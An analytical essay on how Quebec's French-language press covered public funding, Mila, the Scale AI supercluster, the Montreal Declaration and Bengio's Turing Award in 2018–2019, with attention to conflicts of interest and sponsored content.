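# How Quebec's French-language press covered the growth of Montreal's AI sector, 2018–2019

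## The newspapers, the institutes and the money before 2018

In 2018 and 2019 the federal and Quebec governments committed large sums to artificial intelligence in Montreal. The research institute Mila opened new premises there, and its founder, Yoshua Bengio, shared the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. Most Quebecers who followed these events did so through French-language news outlets. This coverage is worth studying because the people best placed to explain the technology were often receiving the money, and few reporters knew enough about the subject to challenge them.

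### The outlets and their technology pages

La Presse, a Montreal daily founded in 1884, dropped its weekday print edition at the start of 2016 and its Saturday one at the end of 2017. By the time AI became a big story, readers got it free on tablets, phones and the web. Power Corporation, the Desmarais family's holding company, owned the paper until mid-2018, when La Presse became a non-profit under a trust. Its main rival for a mass audience was the Journal de Montréal, a tabloid that belongs to Québecor, which also owns the television network TVA. Le Devoir, founded in 1910, is independent, has far fewer readers and is known for politics, culture and ideas. Les Affaires, a business paper that the printing company Transcontinental published at the time, was aimed at managers and investors.

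Radio-Canada, the French-language side of the federal public broadcaster, depends much more on federal funding than on advertising. In 2020–21, it and its English counterpart, the CBC, together received nearly $1.4 billion from the federal government and about $250 million from advertising. (All sums here are in Canadian dollars.) These figures come from *Entraîner l'actualité*, a 2023 university report by Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues on Canadian newspaper coverage of AI, based on some 7,000 articles and interviews with 14 journalists.

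The commercial papers had less room. Dandurand and colleagues note that Canadian newspapers' revenue had fallen from $4.9 billion to $1.9 billion since 2008, and the number of full-time journalists from 13,500 to 10,500. La Presse cut back its technology coverage early. One experienced journalist told the researchers that the paper had given technology its own section, with space and reporters, but that the section did not attract advertisers. A few months later the editors closed it and moved technology stories into the Économie pages. Another interviewee said that Quebec had no version of *Wired*, the American technology magazine.

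The effect shows in where AI stories ran. Of 3,318 articles on AI published in La Presse and Le Devoir between 2012 and 2021, the researchers found 1,108, or a third, in economic sections. (Their summary gives the share as nearly 45 percent, which does not match their detailed count.) Le Devoir published 252 of its 1,118 articles, about 23 percent, in its economic pages and 154 in its technology and science pages. By subtraction, La Presse published 856 of its 2,200 articles, about 39 percent, in its economic pages. AI was therefore a good deal more likely to appear as business news in La Presse than in Le Devoir, though both papers ran most of their coverage in other sections.

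Radio-Canada covered AI on its science and digital culture programmes. Yoshua Bengio's website lists appearances on the radio programmes *La Sphère* and *Les Années lumière* as early as 2015, before the large grants arrived. It also lists a cover and an editorial on AI in *Les Affaires* in October 2016.

### Deep learning, and the man in the middle

Deep learning gets a computer to perform a task by adjusting it to examples, whereas older programs followed rules that people had written out. It uses an artificial neural network, which is made of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and passes on a result. If the input is the pixels of a photograph, the last layer might give the probability that the picture contains a dog. The weights start out random, so the answer is useless at first. A training program then measures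 the error, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to it, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many examples, the network usually does well on new pictures. "Deep" refers to the number of layers. The basic idea dates from the 1950s, when the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built a machine that learned by trial and error. It then lost ground to symbolic AI, which tries to write human reasoning down as explicit rules. Dandurand and colleagues recount that this changed in 2012, when doctoral students of Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto demonstrated results far better than those of any earlier method.

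Bengio had been working on such networks in Montreal for two decades by then. He received his doctorate from McGill University in 1991, according to NEXT Canada's *Yoshua Bengio*, and spent two postdoctoral years in the United States. He became a professor at the Université de Montréal in 1993, and his laboratory became Mila in 2014, according to the career summary he presented to Quebec's National Assembly (Bengio, 2019). The name first stood for the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms. In August 2017 the institute still had a team of only about 150, including 90 graduate students and eight research and development staff, according to slides introducing AI by Côté (2017). *Quebec AI institute Mila opens giant new facility in Montreal* (Mann, 2019) describes Mila as a partnership between the Université de Montréal and McGill, with support from the business school HEC Montréal and the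 engineering school Polytechnique Montréal.

IVADO, the Institute for Data Valorization, is easy to confuse with Mila because the two share member universities. IVADO is an alliance of the Université de Montréal, Polytechnique and HEC, without McGill, and it aims to connect university research in data science with companies that might use it. Polytechnique Montréal announced at the time that Bengio led the project for which IVADO won its large federal grant. He later served as IVADO's scientific director.

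Element AI was the group's commercial member. Bengio and the entrepreneur Jean-François Gagné founded it in 2016 to sell AI to companies that could not build their own. Microsoft's venture fund invested within weeks of the launch, and an American firm bought the company in 2020.

In 2017, a reporter could therefore call Bengio to ask whether the science was sound, whether the public money was well spent, or whether a local start-up had a future. His positions were public knowledge, and universities and governments were urging professors to work with industry. But reporters who quoted him on the promise of AI were also quoting a grant holder and a company founder, whether or not they told their readers.

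### What governments had promised by the end of 2017

The federal research grant came first, on 6 September 2016, when Ottawa awarded $900 million to 13 university projects through a competition judged by international experts. The Government of Canada's *Canada First Research Excellence Fund* (2016) lists $93,562,000 over seven years for the Université de Montréal's IVADO project, under the title "Data Serving Canadians: Deep Learning and Optimization for the Knowledge Revolution". The award was $170,000 smaller than the round's largest, which went to ocean research at Dalhousie University. HEC Montréal's *IVADO receives a $93.6 M grant from Canada First* (2016) called it the largest grant its campus had ever received.

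The federal announcement in Montreal that day was for a larger sum, $213 million, but only part of it was for AI. The money covered three projects, and the other two were in brain health and medical technology. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Bibeau announces $213,187,000 to transform research at Université de Montréal* (2016) described IVADO's plan as research to give computers "quasi-human-level performance", and Polytechnique used the same phrase. Newspapers were therefore starting from source material that already made ambitious claims, whatever excitement they later added.

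The federal government then announced the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy in its March 2017 budget. Department of Finance Canada's *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) puts the funding at $125 million, which CIFAR, a research organisation based in Toronto, would distribute among centres in Montreal, Toronto–Waterloo and Edmonton. The strategy was mainly meant to attract and keep leading academics and to increase the number of trainees and researchers, according to *Le Canada finance une stratégie pancanadienne en Intelligence Artificielle* (2017), published on the Canadian press-release wire CNW. A later joint release by the federal and Quebec governments, CNW's *Le gouvernement du Canada et le gouvernement du Québec annoncent la création*, puts Montreal's share at $40 million.

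The federal AI strategy announced in 2017 was worth $125 million. Dandurand and colleagues write that Ottawa announced $400 million for AI research that year, and they attach to that figure an admiring remark by Gagné, taken from an article by the journalist Sean Silcoff. The federal documents do not support their description. The Government of Canada's *Budget 2017 Measures to Support Clean Technology* (2017) lists up to $400 million over three years for a Venture Capital Catalyst Initiative, run through the Business Development Bank of Canada to increase late-stage financing for Canadian entrepreneurs in any field. Research Money's *Budget 2017 Innovation Measures*, a table from a science-policy newsletter, lists this initiative and the AI strategy on separate lines. My guess is that the error came from confusing those two lines.

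The French-language press reported Montreal's share of the federal money correctly from the start. On 24 March 2017, two days after the budget, La Presse reported in a headline in its tablet edition that Montreal would receive 40 million of the 125 million dollars Ottawa had promised.

Quebec's first AI budget came the same month. The Ministère des Finances du Québec set aside $100 million for an artificial intelligence "super-grappe", or supercluster. Its innovation spending also included $118 million for the life sciences and $46 million for forestry. Half of the AI money was due in the first of five years, according to *A budget that delivers on our goal* by Montréal International, the agency that courts foreign investors for the city. The government argued that the boom had already begun, with Investissement Québec pointing to the considerable funds that large technology companies were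 investing.

The word "super-grappe" later caused confusion, because Ottawa used it for a separate national programme whose winners it named in 2018. By May 2017 Quebec was using just "grappe". CNW's *100 millions de dollars pour la création de la grappe québécoise* (2017) announced a 12-member committee to plan it, drawn from business and the universities. Its co-chairs were Pierre Boivin, head of the investment firm Claridge, and Guy Breton, rector of the Université de Montréal. Breton's university held the IVADO grant and was home to Mila, so it had an obvious interest in the new money he was helping to plan for.

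Counting all of Quebec's money as Montreal's, the three commitments come to roughly $234 million, spread over five to seven years.

### How the press explained AI, up to the end of 2017

Reporters first had to explain what the money was for, which was harder because the term "AI" covered a wide range of techniques. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has said that he never called his own work AI, a term he associated with the symbolic school. He says the public and the media began calling deep learning AI when they took an interest in it around 2013. Dandurand and colleagues think this attributes too much to the press, since scientists, companies and governments also shaped what people understood by the term.

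One interviewee remembered having to spend three minutes of a report explaining what AI was before getting to the news. Another used to attend Bengio's lectures at the Université de Montréal, the only journalist among the students, and watched him enlarge an image down to its pixels to show how a computer tells a meaningless dot from a dog's hair. The students loved it, but the journalist found it far too technical to pass on to the public.

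The press often explained AI when it reported on investment. According to the list on Yoshua Bengio's website, La Presse reported on 21 November 2016 that Google was putting $4.5 million into Montreal, and its tablet edition ran questions and answers on AI and deep learning the same day. Radio-Canada's television science programme *Découverte* devoted a report to the "revolution" of AI in its 2016–17 season. Mila evidently liked the report, since Côté ended her slides with a link to it.

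Some early explanations went well beyond what the technology could do. In 2016 Le Devoir published an article asking what would become of us when robots did all the work. According to Dandurand and colleagues, it described robots as automated units that would replace humans by 2020. They object that the article blurred what machines could do then with what someone expected them to do later. The objection is convincing, since 2020 was only four years away.

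*Entre économie politique des controverses et visibilités controversées* (Blottiere, 2022), a master's thesis that uses the same 14 interviews, includes a Quebec interviewee's franker account of how this happened. The interviewee said that novelty sells in the media, so they looked for a "buzz word" that nobody knew. They understood that much of what they were covering was not really AI, but the word alone was useful to them. Other journalists recalled favourable stories about "cool" technology and a period when companies came to them with talk of small miracles. One estimated that reporters present new technology in a "wow" manner 90 percent of the time.

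The interviewees gave these accounts in the summer of 2021, after the sale of Element AI had embarrassed many people who had praised the company, and hindsight may have sharpened their memories. They are also anonymous and come from both English and French newsrooms, so their accounts are decent evidence of a general mood but poor evidence about any single paper.

By the autumn of 2017 the dangers of AI had become a news subject too. La Presse carried a call for vigilance against "killer robots" in October, and Radio-Canada ran a plea for a treaty against them on 13 November. On 2 and 3 November, the Université de Montréal, Quebec's research funding agency and the city's convention centre held a forum on the responsible development of AI, which led to the Montreal Declaration the following year. CNW's *Montréal s'affiche comme un joueur majeur en intelligence artificielle* advertised the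 forum as a way to position Quebec as a hub for the technology, and named Bengio among its main speakers. Bengio, the best-known voice for Montreal's AI boom, had also become one of the best-known voices on AI's risks, and his own list of press coverage includes both killer-robot items.

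## 2018: the supercluster, Quebec's strategy and the Montreal Declaration

### Ottawa chooses Scale AI

On 15 February 2018, Navdeep Bains, the federal innovation minister, named the five industry groups that would share up to $950 million under the Innovation Superclusters Initiative. One was Scale AI, a Montreal-based consortium that planned to use AI in supply chains. The others worked on digital technology, plant proteins, advanced manufacturing and the ocean economy. Private partners had to match the federal money dollar for dollar.

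When it announced the programme, the Government of Canada (2018) expected it to create more than 50,000 middle-class jobs and add $50 billion to the economy over ten years. It expected over 16,000 of those jobs to come from the Montreal supercluster (Government of Canada, *Canada’s new SCALE.AI Supercluster expected to create over 16,000 middle-class jobs*, 2018). Polytechnique Montréal, which was to help with the supercluster's projects and training, put the expected growth from it at more than $16.5 billion over ten years.

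The national and Montreal forecasts both work out to about $1 million of growth per job. Someone may have estimated either growth or jobs and calculated the other from it, in which case a newspaper that printed both figures was reporting only one independent estimate.

Bains called a supercluster "a made-in-Canada Silicon Valley" that would create tens of thousands of jobs, according to *Ontario supercluster among 5 Canadian tech groups*, a news report that the University of Waterloo reposted. He had been using the comparison since at least October 2017, when he set out on a tour to present the nine proposals shortlisted from 50. The Government of Canada's *Le ministre Bains lancera une tournée nationale à Halifax* quoted him then describing superclusters as regions with strong economies, like Silicon Valley. The comparison doesn't fit Scale AI very well, because Scale AI was a funding consortium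 with members in Quebec, Ontario and elsewhere rather than a single region.

La Presse carried two articles on the programme by Joël-Denis Bellavance, "Ottawa investira 950 millions dans cinq supergrappes" and "Des 'aimants' pour l'emploi, dit Ottawa" ("'Magnets' for jobs, says Ottawa"). In English, the Ottawa Business Journal's *Feds names five ‘superclusters’ that will share $950M in government cash* (2018) reported that the winners had raised $1.5 billion between them, well above the required match, and that each would receive between $150 million and $250 million. Asked whether the superclusters could help with the competitive threat from American tax cuts and the uncertain future of the North American Free Trade Agreement, Bains answered that they would unlock hundreds of millions of dollars. The question was reasonable, but it assumed that the programme would work. The article also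 said that the minister "insisted" on at least 50,000 jobs, which came close to promising what the morning's release had presented as an expectation.

IVADO (2018) named Scale AI's two co-chairs the same day. Louis Roy was president of the company OPTEL. Hélène Desmarais chaired the board of HEC Montréal, one of IVADO's three founding schools, and ran a business incubator in the city. She is married to Paul Desmarais Jr., then co-chief executive of Power Corporation, which still owned La Presse that February. Readers of a La Presse story on Scale AI would have had good reason to want this connection disclosed, though it is not evidence that anyone interfered with the paper's reporting.

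### Quebec's plan

The province presented its own strategy on 21 June 2018. It came from the committee that Quebec had set up a year earlier to plan its AI cluster. Guy Breton and Pierre Boivin still led the committee, and Dominique Anglade, the deputy premier and economy minister, joined them for the presentation.

The Gouvernement du Québec's *Rapport du comité d'orientation de la grappe en intelligence artificielle* listed five aims for the strategy. One concerned university research. The others were to train more people in the digital sciences, get AI into use across the economy, make Quebec an international centre of expertise on responsible AI, and support the organisations that held the "ecosystem" together. Promoters and reporters used that word, *écosystème*, for Montreal's linked universities, institutes, start-ups, investors and public funders. University leaders and executives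 had therefore advised the government to support research, training and the bodies that linked universities to business. The advice may have been good, but some of the people giving it, Breton among them, stood to gain from it, so a reporter looking for an independent opinion of the plan needed to go outside the committee.

The aim on responsible AI is the most interesting of the five because it made ethics part of an economic strategy. The government had begun linking the two in March. The Gouvernement du Québec's *Le Québec jette les bases d'un observatoire mondial sur les impacts sociétaux* announced work on an observatory to study AI's effects on society, and presented the project as a sign of Quebec's leadership. The same release mentioned $5 million from the provincial budget for Montréal International to help set up an international AI organisation. An investment agency is a little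 strange in that role, unless one purpose was to attract people and money to the city.

### Who wrote and who paid for Le Devoir's AI pages

On Saturday 22 September 2018, nine days before a provincial election, Le Devoir published six articles on AI. Mila listed them on its website that day. Bengio wrote the first, "Vers une plaque tournante de l'IA à Montréal" ("Towards an AI hub in Montreal"). Hélène Roulot-Ganzmann and Etienne Plamondon Emond each wrote two, among them "L'IA comme moteur du développement économique" ("AI as an engine of economic development") and "Éthique de l'IA: les citoyens se prononcent" ("AI ethics: citizens have their say"). The sixth, by Éric Desrosiers, had Anglade's name in its headline. It reported that Anglade, then a minister in the government seeking re-election, thought government would have a central role to play.

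These were probably not ordinary news articles. On 18 September, Le Devoir (2018) told readers to expect a new special supplement from the 22nd. On 21 September, it advertised "Le Québec, plaque tournante mondiale" ("Quebec, a global hub") for the next day and marked it "une présentation", the usual wording for pages with an outside backer. Bengio's title also uses the phrase *plaque tournante*, and the date matches. The AI articles therefore likely belonged to the supplement, but this evidence doesn't prove it or identify the backer.

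Mila described them in its notice simply as articles in Le Devoir, so readers who came through the institute's website would have had no hint that they belonged to a sponsored supplement. Bengio had also already written for the paper on his own account. On 2 December 2017, it printed his reply to a critical article that had named him and his institute several times. The title of his reply translates as "The artificial intelligence community has done its homework".

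The financing is much clearer for a supplement of 25–26 May 2019, Le Devoir's *L’industrie fait sa révolution* (2019), on the "fourth industrial revolution". The phrase refers to factories in which machines, suppliers and customers exchange data automatically. The earlier revolutions were mechanisation, mass production and automation. The supplement was number 9 in a series of 10, and Le Devoir's *L’Internet des objets, c’est maintenant!* (2019), on connected objects, had appeared a month before. According to a notice in the May issue, the paper's special publications team produced the pages with the support of the advertisers in them, the advertisers had no right to review the texts, and the newsroom took no part.

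The bylined reporters, Roulot-Ganzmann, Plamondon Emond and Émilie Corriveau, are all credited as "collaboration spéciale", which indicates outside contributors. The first two had written four of the six articles of September 2018. Alexandre Moïse, a professor at the Université de Sherbrooke's business school, complained in an opinion piece that AI research dealt almost entirely with computing and neglected how an organisation should judge the technology's value. He added that his own school was working on this question. The visible advertisers included Concordia University, which advertised on the cover, and CIMEQ, an electronics development centre.

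A third advertiser, a network called Fin-ML, promoted its training programme in machine learning for finance on the same page as an article whose expert directed that programme. The article, by Plamondon Emond on page 7, describes a project at the Montreal Exchange, where regulators hoped AI would help them spot market manipulation. One example is spoofing, in which a trader places a large number of sell orders, intending to cancel them a moment later, so that the price falls and the trader can buy cheaply. This can take milliseconds, too fast for a person to see. The Exchange had signed a three-year agreement with IVADO to look for suspicious patterns with machine learning. The article's expert is Manuel Morales, a mathematics professor at the Université de Montréal who was working on the project. A full-page article about Fin-ML on the next page, labelled "contenu partenaire" (partner content),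 names Morales as director of the training programme.

None of this breaks the rule in the notice. Advertisers can buy space without seeing the texts, and Morales was an obvious person to interview because he was doing the work. But a reader of page 7 learned about his project from an article and his programme from an advertisement, and the connection between the two appeared only on the next page.

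IVADO appears throughout the supplement, including in connection with the Exchange project and in the lead article, an interview with its director general, Gilles Savard. He told Roulot-Ganzmann that Quebec companies were not very advanced, partly because a weak Canadian dollar made exporting easy and gave them what he called a premium of about 25 percent on inefficiency. For small firms, failing to adapt would be "la mort certaine", certain death. He said companies should first work out a strategy, and that IVADO could help by connecting them with academics. Savard was therefore recommending a service that his own institute offered. Roulot-Ganzmann challenged him once, asking whether companies might be right to wait while the technology was still changing. Savard replied that they would fall too far behind, although he conceded that the field now had many players and that not all of them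 were reliable. The April supplement also opened with an article that introduced its subject by referring to a few months spent at the head of IVADO.

The supplement was still better journalism than its financing might suggest, though the newsroom had no part in it. José Fernandez, a computer security specialist at Polytechnique, said that factories' existing control systems were very vulnerable to attack. Marc Stephens, who ran market analysis at the Exchange's regulatory division, questioned whether his division could defend alerts from deep learning, the method that had made Montreal famous, before a judge, because nobody can follow how such a system reaches its answer. Yves Proteau, co-president of the Quebec City metal parts maker APN, said that data analysis and algorithms had raised productivity on one assembly line by 50 percent. He also said that his company would be unprofitable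 if it still had the ratio of employees it had three years earlier, but it was hiring anyway because it was growing. His remark is directly relevant to the government's job forecast.

### The announcement of 6 December

Justin Trudeau announced Scale AI's funding on 6 December 2018 at a G7 conference on AI in Montreal. Three organisations issued press releases that day, and the differences between the releases show what a careful reporter could have found just by comparing them.

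The Government of Canada's *Le premier ministre annonce un investissement dans l'intelligence artificielle* (2018) promised up to nearly $230 million, which private partners would match. It forecast more than 16,000 jobs and more than $16 billion in growth over ten years. The federal money came out of the $950 million already announced in February. SCALE AI (2018) made this clearer by describing the news as the conclusion of a contribution agreement following its selection in February. But it dropped the "up to" and added the provincial money to reach a headline figure of $290 million.

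Quebec's share was $60 million over five years. The breakdown appeared only in the second paragraph of the province's release, the Gouvernement du Québec's *Intelligence artificielle* (2018). Industrial projects in Quebec would get $20 million. The other $40 million would support the activities of Scale AI and IVADO Labs, an organisation created to help companies carry out the supercluster's projects. Two-thirds of the provincial money would therefore go to these two intermediaries, but the release did not specify how much each would get.

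Only the federal release included the job forecast. Quebec left it out, as did Scale AI, the organisation that would have to produce the jobs. Scale AI did mention that supply chains already provided almost a million jobs in Canada, but that figure was not an estimate of what the new money would achieve.

The federal and provincial contributions come to $290 million, or about $18,100 for each of the 16,000 promised jobs. If private partners matched the federal share exactly, the total would be $520 million, or $32,500 per job. The public money per job equals roughly nine months' full-time pay at Quebec's minimum wage, then $12 an hour, so the subsidy could not pay for 16,000 lasting jobs by itself. The forecast depended on companies becoming more competitive through AI, growing, and hiring people they would not have hired otherwise. To check it, a reporter would have needed to know how many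 of the jobs would have appeared without the programme, whether the total accounted for jobs lost to automation, and how long a job had to last to count. The federal release contains none of this information, and no explanation of why Scale AI, with about 24 percent of the federal supercluster money, was expected to produce about 32 percent of the jobs.

English-language trade coverage could repeat the supercluster's figures with little scrutiny. Mann (2018), in *Trudeau announces $230 million for Montreal artificial intelligence supercluster SCALE.AI*, opened with the federal sum and wrote that the project "is expected to create 16,000 jobs", without saying in that sentence who expected it. The money moved slowly. The first projects Scale AI later announced involved up to $2 million in federal funds, according to the Government of Canada's *SCALE.AI va de l'avant avec ses premiers projets*.

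The releases also gave reporters seven people to quote. Four were politicians: Trudeau, Bains, the French digital minister Mounir Mahjoubi and Pierre Fitzgibbon, who had become Quebec's economy minister after the October election. The other three were Scale AI's two co-chairs and its vice-chair, Pearl Sullivan, dean of engineering at the University of Waterloo. The seven included no independent economists or employees of companies that might automate.

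Fitzgibbon's quotation differs between the federal and provincial releases. In the federal release, the funding was potentially the start of a new chapter in Quebec's economic history that was being written. In the provincial release, it was a chapter that could be written. Presumably an aide had edited the text, which is normal practice, but it means that a minister may never have spoken the words a newspaper attributes to him.

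### The Declaration and the call for law

Two days before Trudeau's announcement, about 500 people gathered at the Society for Arts and Technology in Montreal for the signing of the Montreal Declaration. The Université de Montréal had prepared it with the Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's research funding agency. According to Mila's *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the work took more than a year and included consultations with citizens, experts, officials, industry, civil society groups and professional orders. The organisers had collected opinions online and in bookstores, and the text had gone through several versions since the forum of November 2017.

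The Declaration, which the Université de Montréal (2023) publishes in French, has ten principles: well-being, autonomy, privacy, solidarity, democratic participation, equity, diversity, prudence, responsibility and sustainable development. Some are specific. Under the principle on responsibility, for example, a human being must make any decision to kill, and under the one on democratic participation, people should be able to understand and challenge AI decisions that affect them. Anyone can sign. A company that signs and then ignores the principles faces no penalty under the Declaration, though its reputation may suffer.

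The organisers wrote that public deliberation would help to settle ethical disputes collectively, improve the quality of thinking about AI and give the resulting proposals more legitimacy. The Conversation's *The Montréal Declaration*, an essay from inside the project, stressed the wide consensus behind the text and described the principles as a basis for new rules. There are also practical arguments for starting with principles. Researchers can adopt a principle at once, while a statute takes years, and a law passed in Quebec does little about a system built in California. People also have to agree on what matters before a legislature can write it into law.

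Pierre Trudel, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, used his column in Le Devoir to call for binding law on data. One argument for such a law is that deep learning needs large collections of examples, which in many commercial uses are records about people. Rules on who may collect those records, and for what purpose, can therefore constrain AI systems before they are built. A law also binds companies that would never sign a declaration, which are likely to be the ones that need watching. It gives people whose data a company has misused a right they can enforce through a regulator or a court, which a statement of principles does not.

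Le Devoir had given space to both approaches, since its September package included the article on citizens and AI ethics. The two overlap, because the Declaration also calls on politicians to put a framework in place quickly and to anticipate serious risks. Its organisers could therefore have supported Trudel's demand without giving anything up. The disagreement is over what the principles do in the meantime. The year of consultation was well spent if they help prepare legislation, but they do some harm if they let governments and companies show concern while putting legislation off.

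The supercluster funding was an early test of whether governments would apply the Montreal Declaration's principles, because they can attach conditions to funding without passing a law. The three releases of 6 December mentioned responsible AI, human rights and a planned international expert group with France. None mentioned the Declaration or any requirement that Scale AI's projects follow its principles.

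## 2019: Mila's new premises and the Turing Award

### The move to Mile-Ex

On 13 December 2018, a week after Trudeau's Scale AI announcement, the Caisse de dépôt et placement du Québec announced a space for start-ups inside Mila's future premises. The Caisse, which invests mainly for Quebec's public pension and insurance plans, held $308.3 billion in net assets that June. It named nine companies that would each spend 12 months there with access to Mila's resources and the Caisse's advisers. Paladin AI was building a training platform for pilots and technicians, InVivo AI wanted to predict whether new drugs would be toxic, UEAT designed online ordering for restaurants, and another company analysed data for cyclists.

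The Caisse and Mila chose companies partly for their teams and their intention to sell an AI product. They also required a research plan consistent with Mila's values, though the announcement doesn't explain how anyone checked this. The Scale AI releases a week earlier lacked this sort of condition.

Mila officially opened its new premises on 28 January 2019, before Quebec's economy minister, Pierre Fitzgibbon, and more than 200 guests. The premises occupied over 90,000 square feet in the O Mile-Ex complex, a former textile factory on Saint-Urbain Street. According to Mann, the neighbours included Element AI, the Royal Bank's Borealis AI, Facebook's AI laboratory, the French company Thales and Scale AI. National Observer also lists IVADO. A reporter could therefore have covered much of Montreal's AI sector from within the complex, but would probably have had to look elsewhere for sources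 with no stake in the sector.

Quebec's economy ministry was to give Mila $80 million over five years, and another $44 million was to come through CIFAR, the research organisation that distributed the federal AI strategy's money. Mila (2019) mentioned the federal strategy but named CIFAR as the source, so readers who didn't know CIFAR could easily have missed that Ottawa was paying. The release also included a promise of an "important" private contribution, without an amount. It didn't explain whether the $80 million was part of the $100 million that Quebec had set aside for AI in 2017, so adding the two figures could count some public money twice.

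Pierre Boivin presented these figures as chairman of Mila's board. He also co-chaired the committee behind the provincial strategy that Mila was now carrying out. The release listed both titles, and a newspaper quoting him on the value of the investment needed to list them too.

Mila and Global News gave different figures for the number of people in the new premises. Mila planned for more than 375 of its own members, including professors, graduate students and technical staff, plus 125 researchers and experts from partner companies and institutions. Global News' *Massive new centre for AI research opens in Montreal* (2019) reported more than 35 professors and more than 300 researchers, which seems to leave out the partners' people. The article counted 13 corporate laboratories, where Mila's release said "a dozen", and 10 student start-ups, which were separate from the Caisse's nine companies.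 It also gave the size of the whole building as 90,000 square feet, the figure the release gave for Mila's own space. Because the 375 was a planned number, comparing it with the team of 150 from August 2017 could exaggerate how much Mila had already grown.

### Business news from the start

The release's subtitle described Mila as a unique research centre "for Quebec's economic development". Boivin said Mila's work focused on innovation in companies, training talent for them, creating new companies and technology transfer. Fitzgibbon began his statement with the need to create more wealth. Reporters who covered the opening as business news were following Mila's description of itself.

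Fitzgibbon's French statement called AI a part of the economy that was now "incontournable", meaning impossible to ignore. In Mila's English text, this became "inevitable", a slightly stronger claim. That wording was consistent with the account of one journalist interviewed by Dandurand and colleagues, who described a general acceptance that AI research and deployment would inevitably continue.

In the release, Bengio spoke of socially responsible AI and a dialogue about its effects, but he told the guests that other countries were "pressing on the gas" and investing billions, and that Mila had to be able to compete. Mann quoted the remarks about competition, and Global News quoted Bengio calling AI the tool of the next industrial revolution. Neither used his sentence on responsibility, so their readers got only the competitive side of his message. This needn't reflect a lack of interest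 in ethics, since reporters who attend an event prefer what they heard there to dull prepared quotations.

Brady Neal, a master's student, gave Global News a good explanation of why AI systems need so many examples. He said a machine that has seen one tiger won't recognise other tigers and won't know what isn't a tiger.

The French-language press had taken an interest in Mila well before the opening. Yoshua Bengio's website lists a La Presse item from July 2018 headlined with a quotation from Valérie Pisano, Mila's chief executive: "We're going to create a unique fabric for all these people in AI." Le Devoir ran a visit to "the heart of MILA" that August. On 12 December, Radio-Canada ran a headline about Canada's visa system holding back Montreal's ambitions in AI. The same day, the American journal *Science* ran one about Canada refusing visas to dozens of Africans for a big AI conference.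 Radio-Canada's headline emphasized the harm to Montreal, while the one in *Science* focused on the people who couldn't come, though headlines are a poor guide to the articles beneath them.

Samsung opened its new laboratory at Mila in early May 2019. Mila's announcement gave the laboratory's size as 2,000 square feet, about 2 percent of the institute's floor area. Samsung's news service had already announced an AI laboratory at the Université de Montréal in September 2017, so a reporter covering the Mila laboratory as a new investment would have needed to ask how much the company was adding rather than moving.

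### Rents in Mile-Ex and Parc-Extension

Mile-Ex covers only half a square kilometre. National Observer reported that people knew it for quirky architecture, artists' studios and a few bars and restaurants before the technology companies came. A person quoted in the article said a home across the street had just sold for $1.5 million. One sale proves very little, and the buyer may have had nothing to do with AI.

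The more serious dispute concerned Parc-Extension, a nearby neighbourhood with many low-income tenants. The Université de Montréal was building a science campus called MIL on a former rail yard just south of the neighbourhood. According to an English-language article preserved by News Sniffer, a site that tracks changes to news stories, the development was the size of 53 football pitches, and 2,200 students, faculty and staff used the first building every day. The campus was meant to strengthen Montreal's reputation in AI. The article also described a hope that Parc-Extension would become the next Mile End, the district that changed when the video game company Ubisoft arrived.

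Many tenants feared that. Christine Paré, a New Democratic Party candidate in the area, said in a report on iNFOnews, a British Columbia news site, that landlords were evicting people and that rents had tripled in five years, though her own figures, from about $500 a month to between $1,000 and $1,500, show that they had doubled or tripled. *Parc-Extension Struggles to Keep Its Identity Amidst Major Changes*, an article in the Montreal student newspaper The Link, describes a visit to Abdul Waheed, who lived with his wife and three children in a one-bedroom apartment near the new campus. The children had the bedroom, the parents slept in the living room, and the kitchen cupboards didn't close.

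These accounts don't separate the effects of AI companies, the campus and rising rents across the city. The timing suggests that AI was not the original cause. According to a brief by the Comité d'action de Parc-Extension, a local advocacy group, residents had raised gentrification (the arrival of richer households, which pushes up rents) at public consultations on the rail yard in 2007 and 2013, before the large AI grants. AI became part of the complaint later, when the university proposed a "digital intelligence" innovation centre and Fumagalli argued in another brief that the centre would speed up a process the campus had already been contributing to for years.

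The rents therefore could not be blamed simply on Mila. But the city's consultation office had been hearing about the issue for 12 years, so a journalist writing about the excitement in Mile-Ex in 2019 could have asked about it.

### What the Turing Award rewarded

On 27 March 2019 the New York-based Association for Computing Machinery announced that Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun would share the 2018 Turing Award and its US$1 million. They were honoured for "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" that made deep neural networks "a critical component of computing", according to the citation reproduced in McGill University's *Yoshua Bengio receives Turing award* (2019). The prize was therefore for the method as a whole, which the three men had kept working on when most of their colleagues thought it hopeless.

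Mila's *Yoshua Bengio is awarded the 'the Nobel Prize of computing'* lists three contributions of Bengio's own. In the 1990s he combined neural networks with models of sequences, and AT&T and NCR used the ideas in a system for reading handwritten cheques. A neural network alone can estimate which character a patch of ink represents. A sequence model adds information about which characters tend to follow one another, so the system can choose the most likely reading of the whole line, even if one character is smudged.

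His second contribution concerned language. A simple program treats "cat" and "dog" as unrelated symbols, so nothing it learns about one helps with the other. In a 2000 paper, Bengio trained a network to predict the next word in a text while learning a list of numbers for each word. Words used in similar ways get similar lists, so the network can apply what it has learned about "cat" to "dog". His group later worked on "attention", which lets a translation system give some words of the original more weight than others as it produces each word of the translation.

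The third was the generative adversarial network, which he developed with Ian Goodfellow. One network produces images, and a second is trained to tell them from real ones. The first adjusts its weights to make that harder, and after enough rounds of training both, the images can look real. Mila's release presented this as a "fascinating" kind of machine creativity. It didn't mention that the same technique can produce convincing fakes, although Bengio's press list includes a story that American public radio ran a year earlier on fake audio and video.

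### How the institutions told the story

Institutions supplied reporters with the comparison between the Turing Award and the Nobel Prize. Farrow (2019), in a French release for CIFAR, noted that people often called the award the "prix Nobel d'informatique". Mila put the comparison in its headline and quoted Bengio repeating it. Quebec's natural sciences and technology research fund also used it, in CNW's *Yoshua Bengio et Louis Taillefer, lauréats du Prix d'excellence 2019 du FRQNT*. By June, Bengio was describing the prize to the National Assembly as the equivalent of the Nobel in his field. The comparison is fair as to rank, since computer scientists have no higher award, but readers learn nothing from it about the work.

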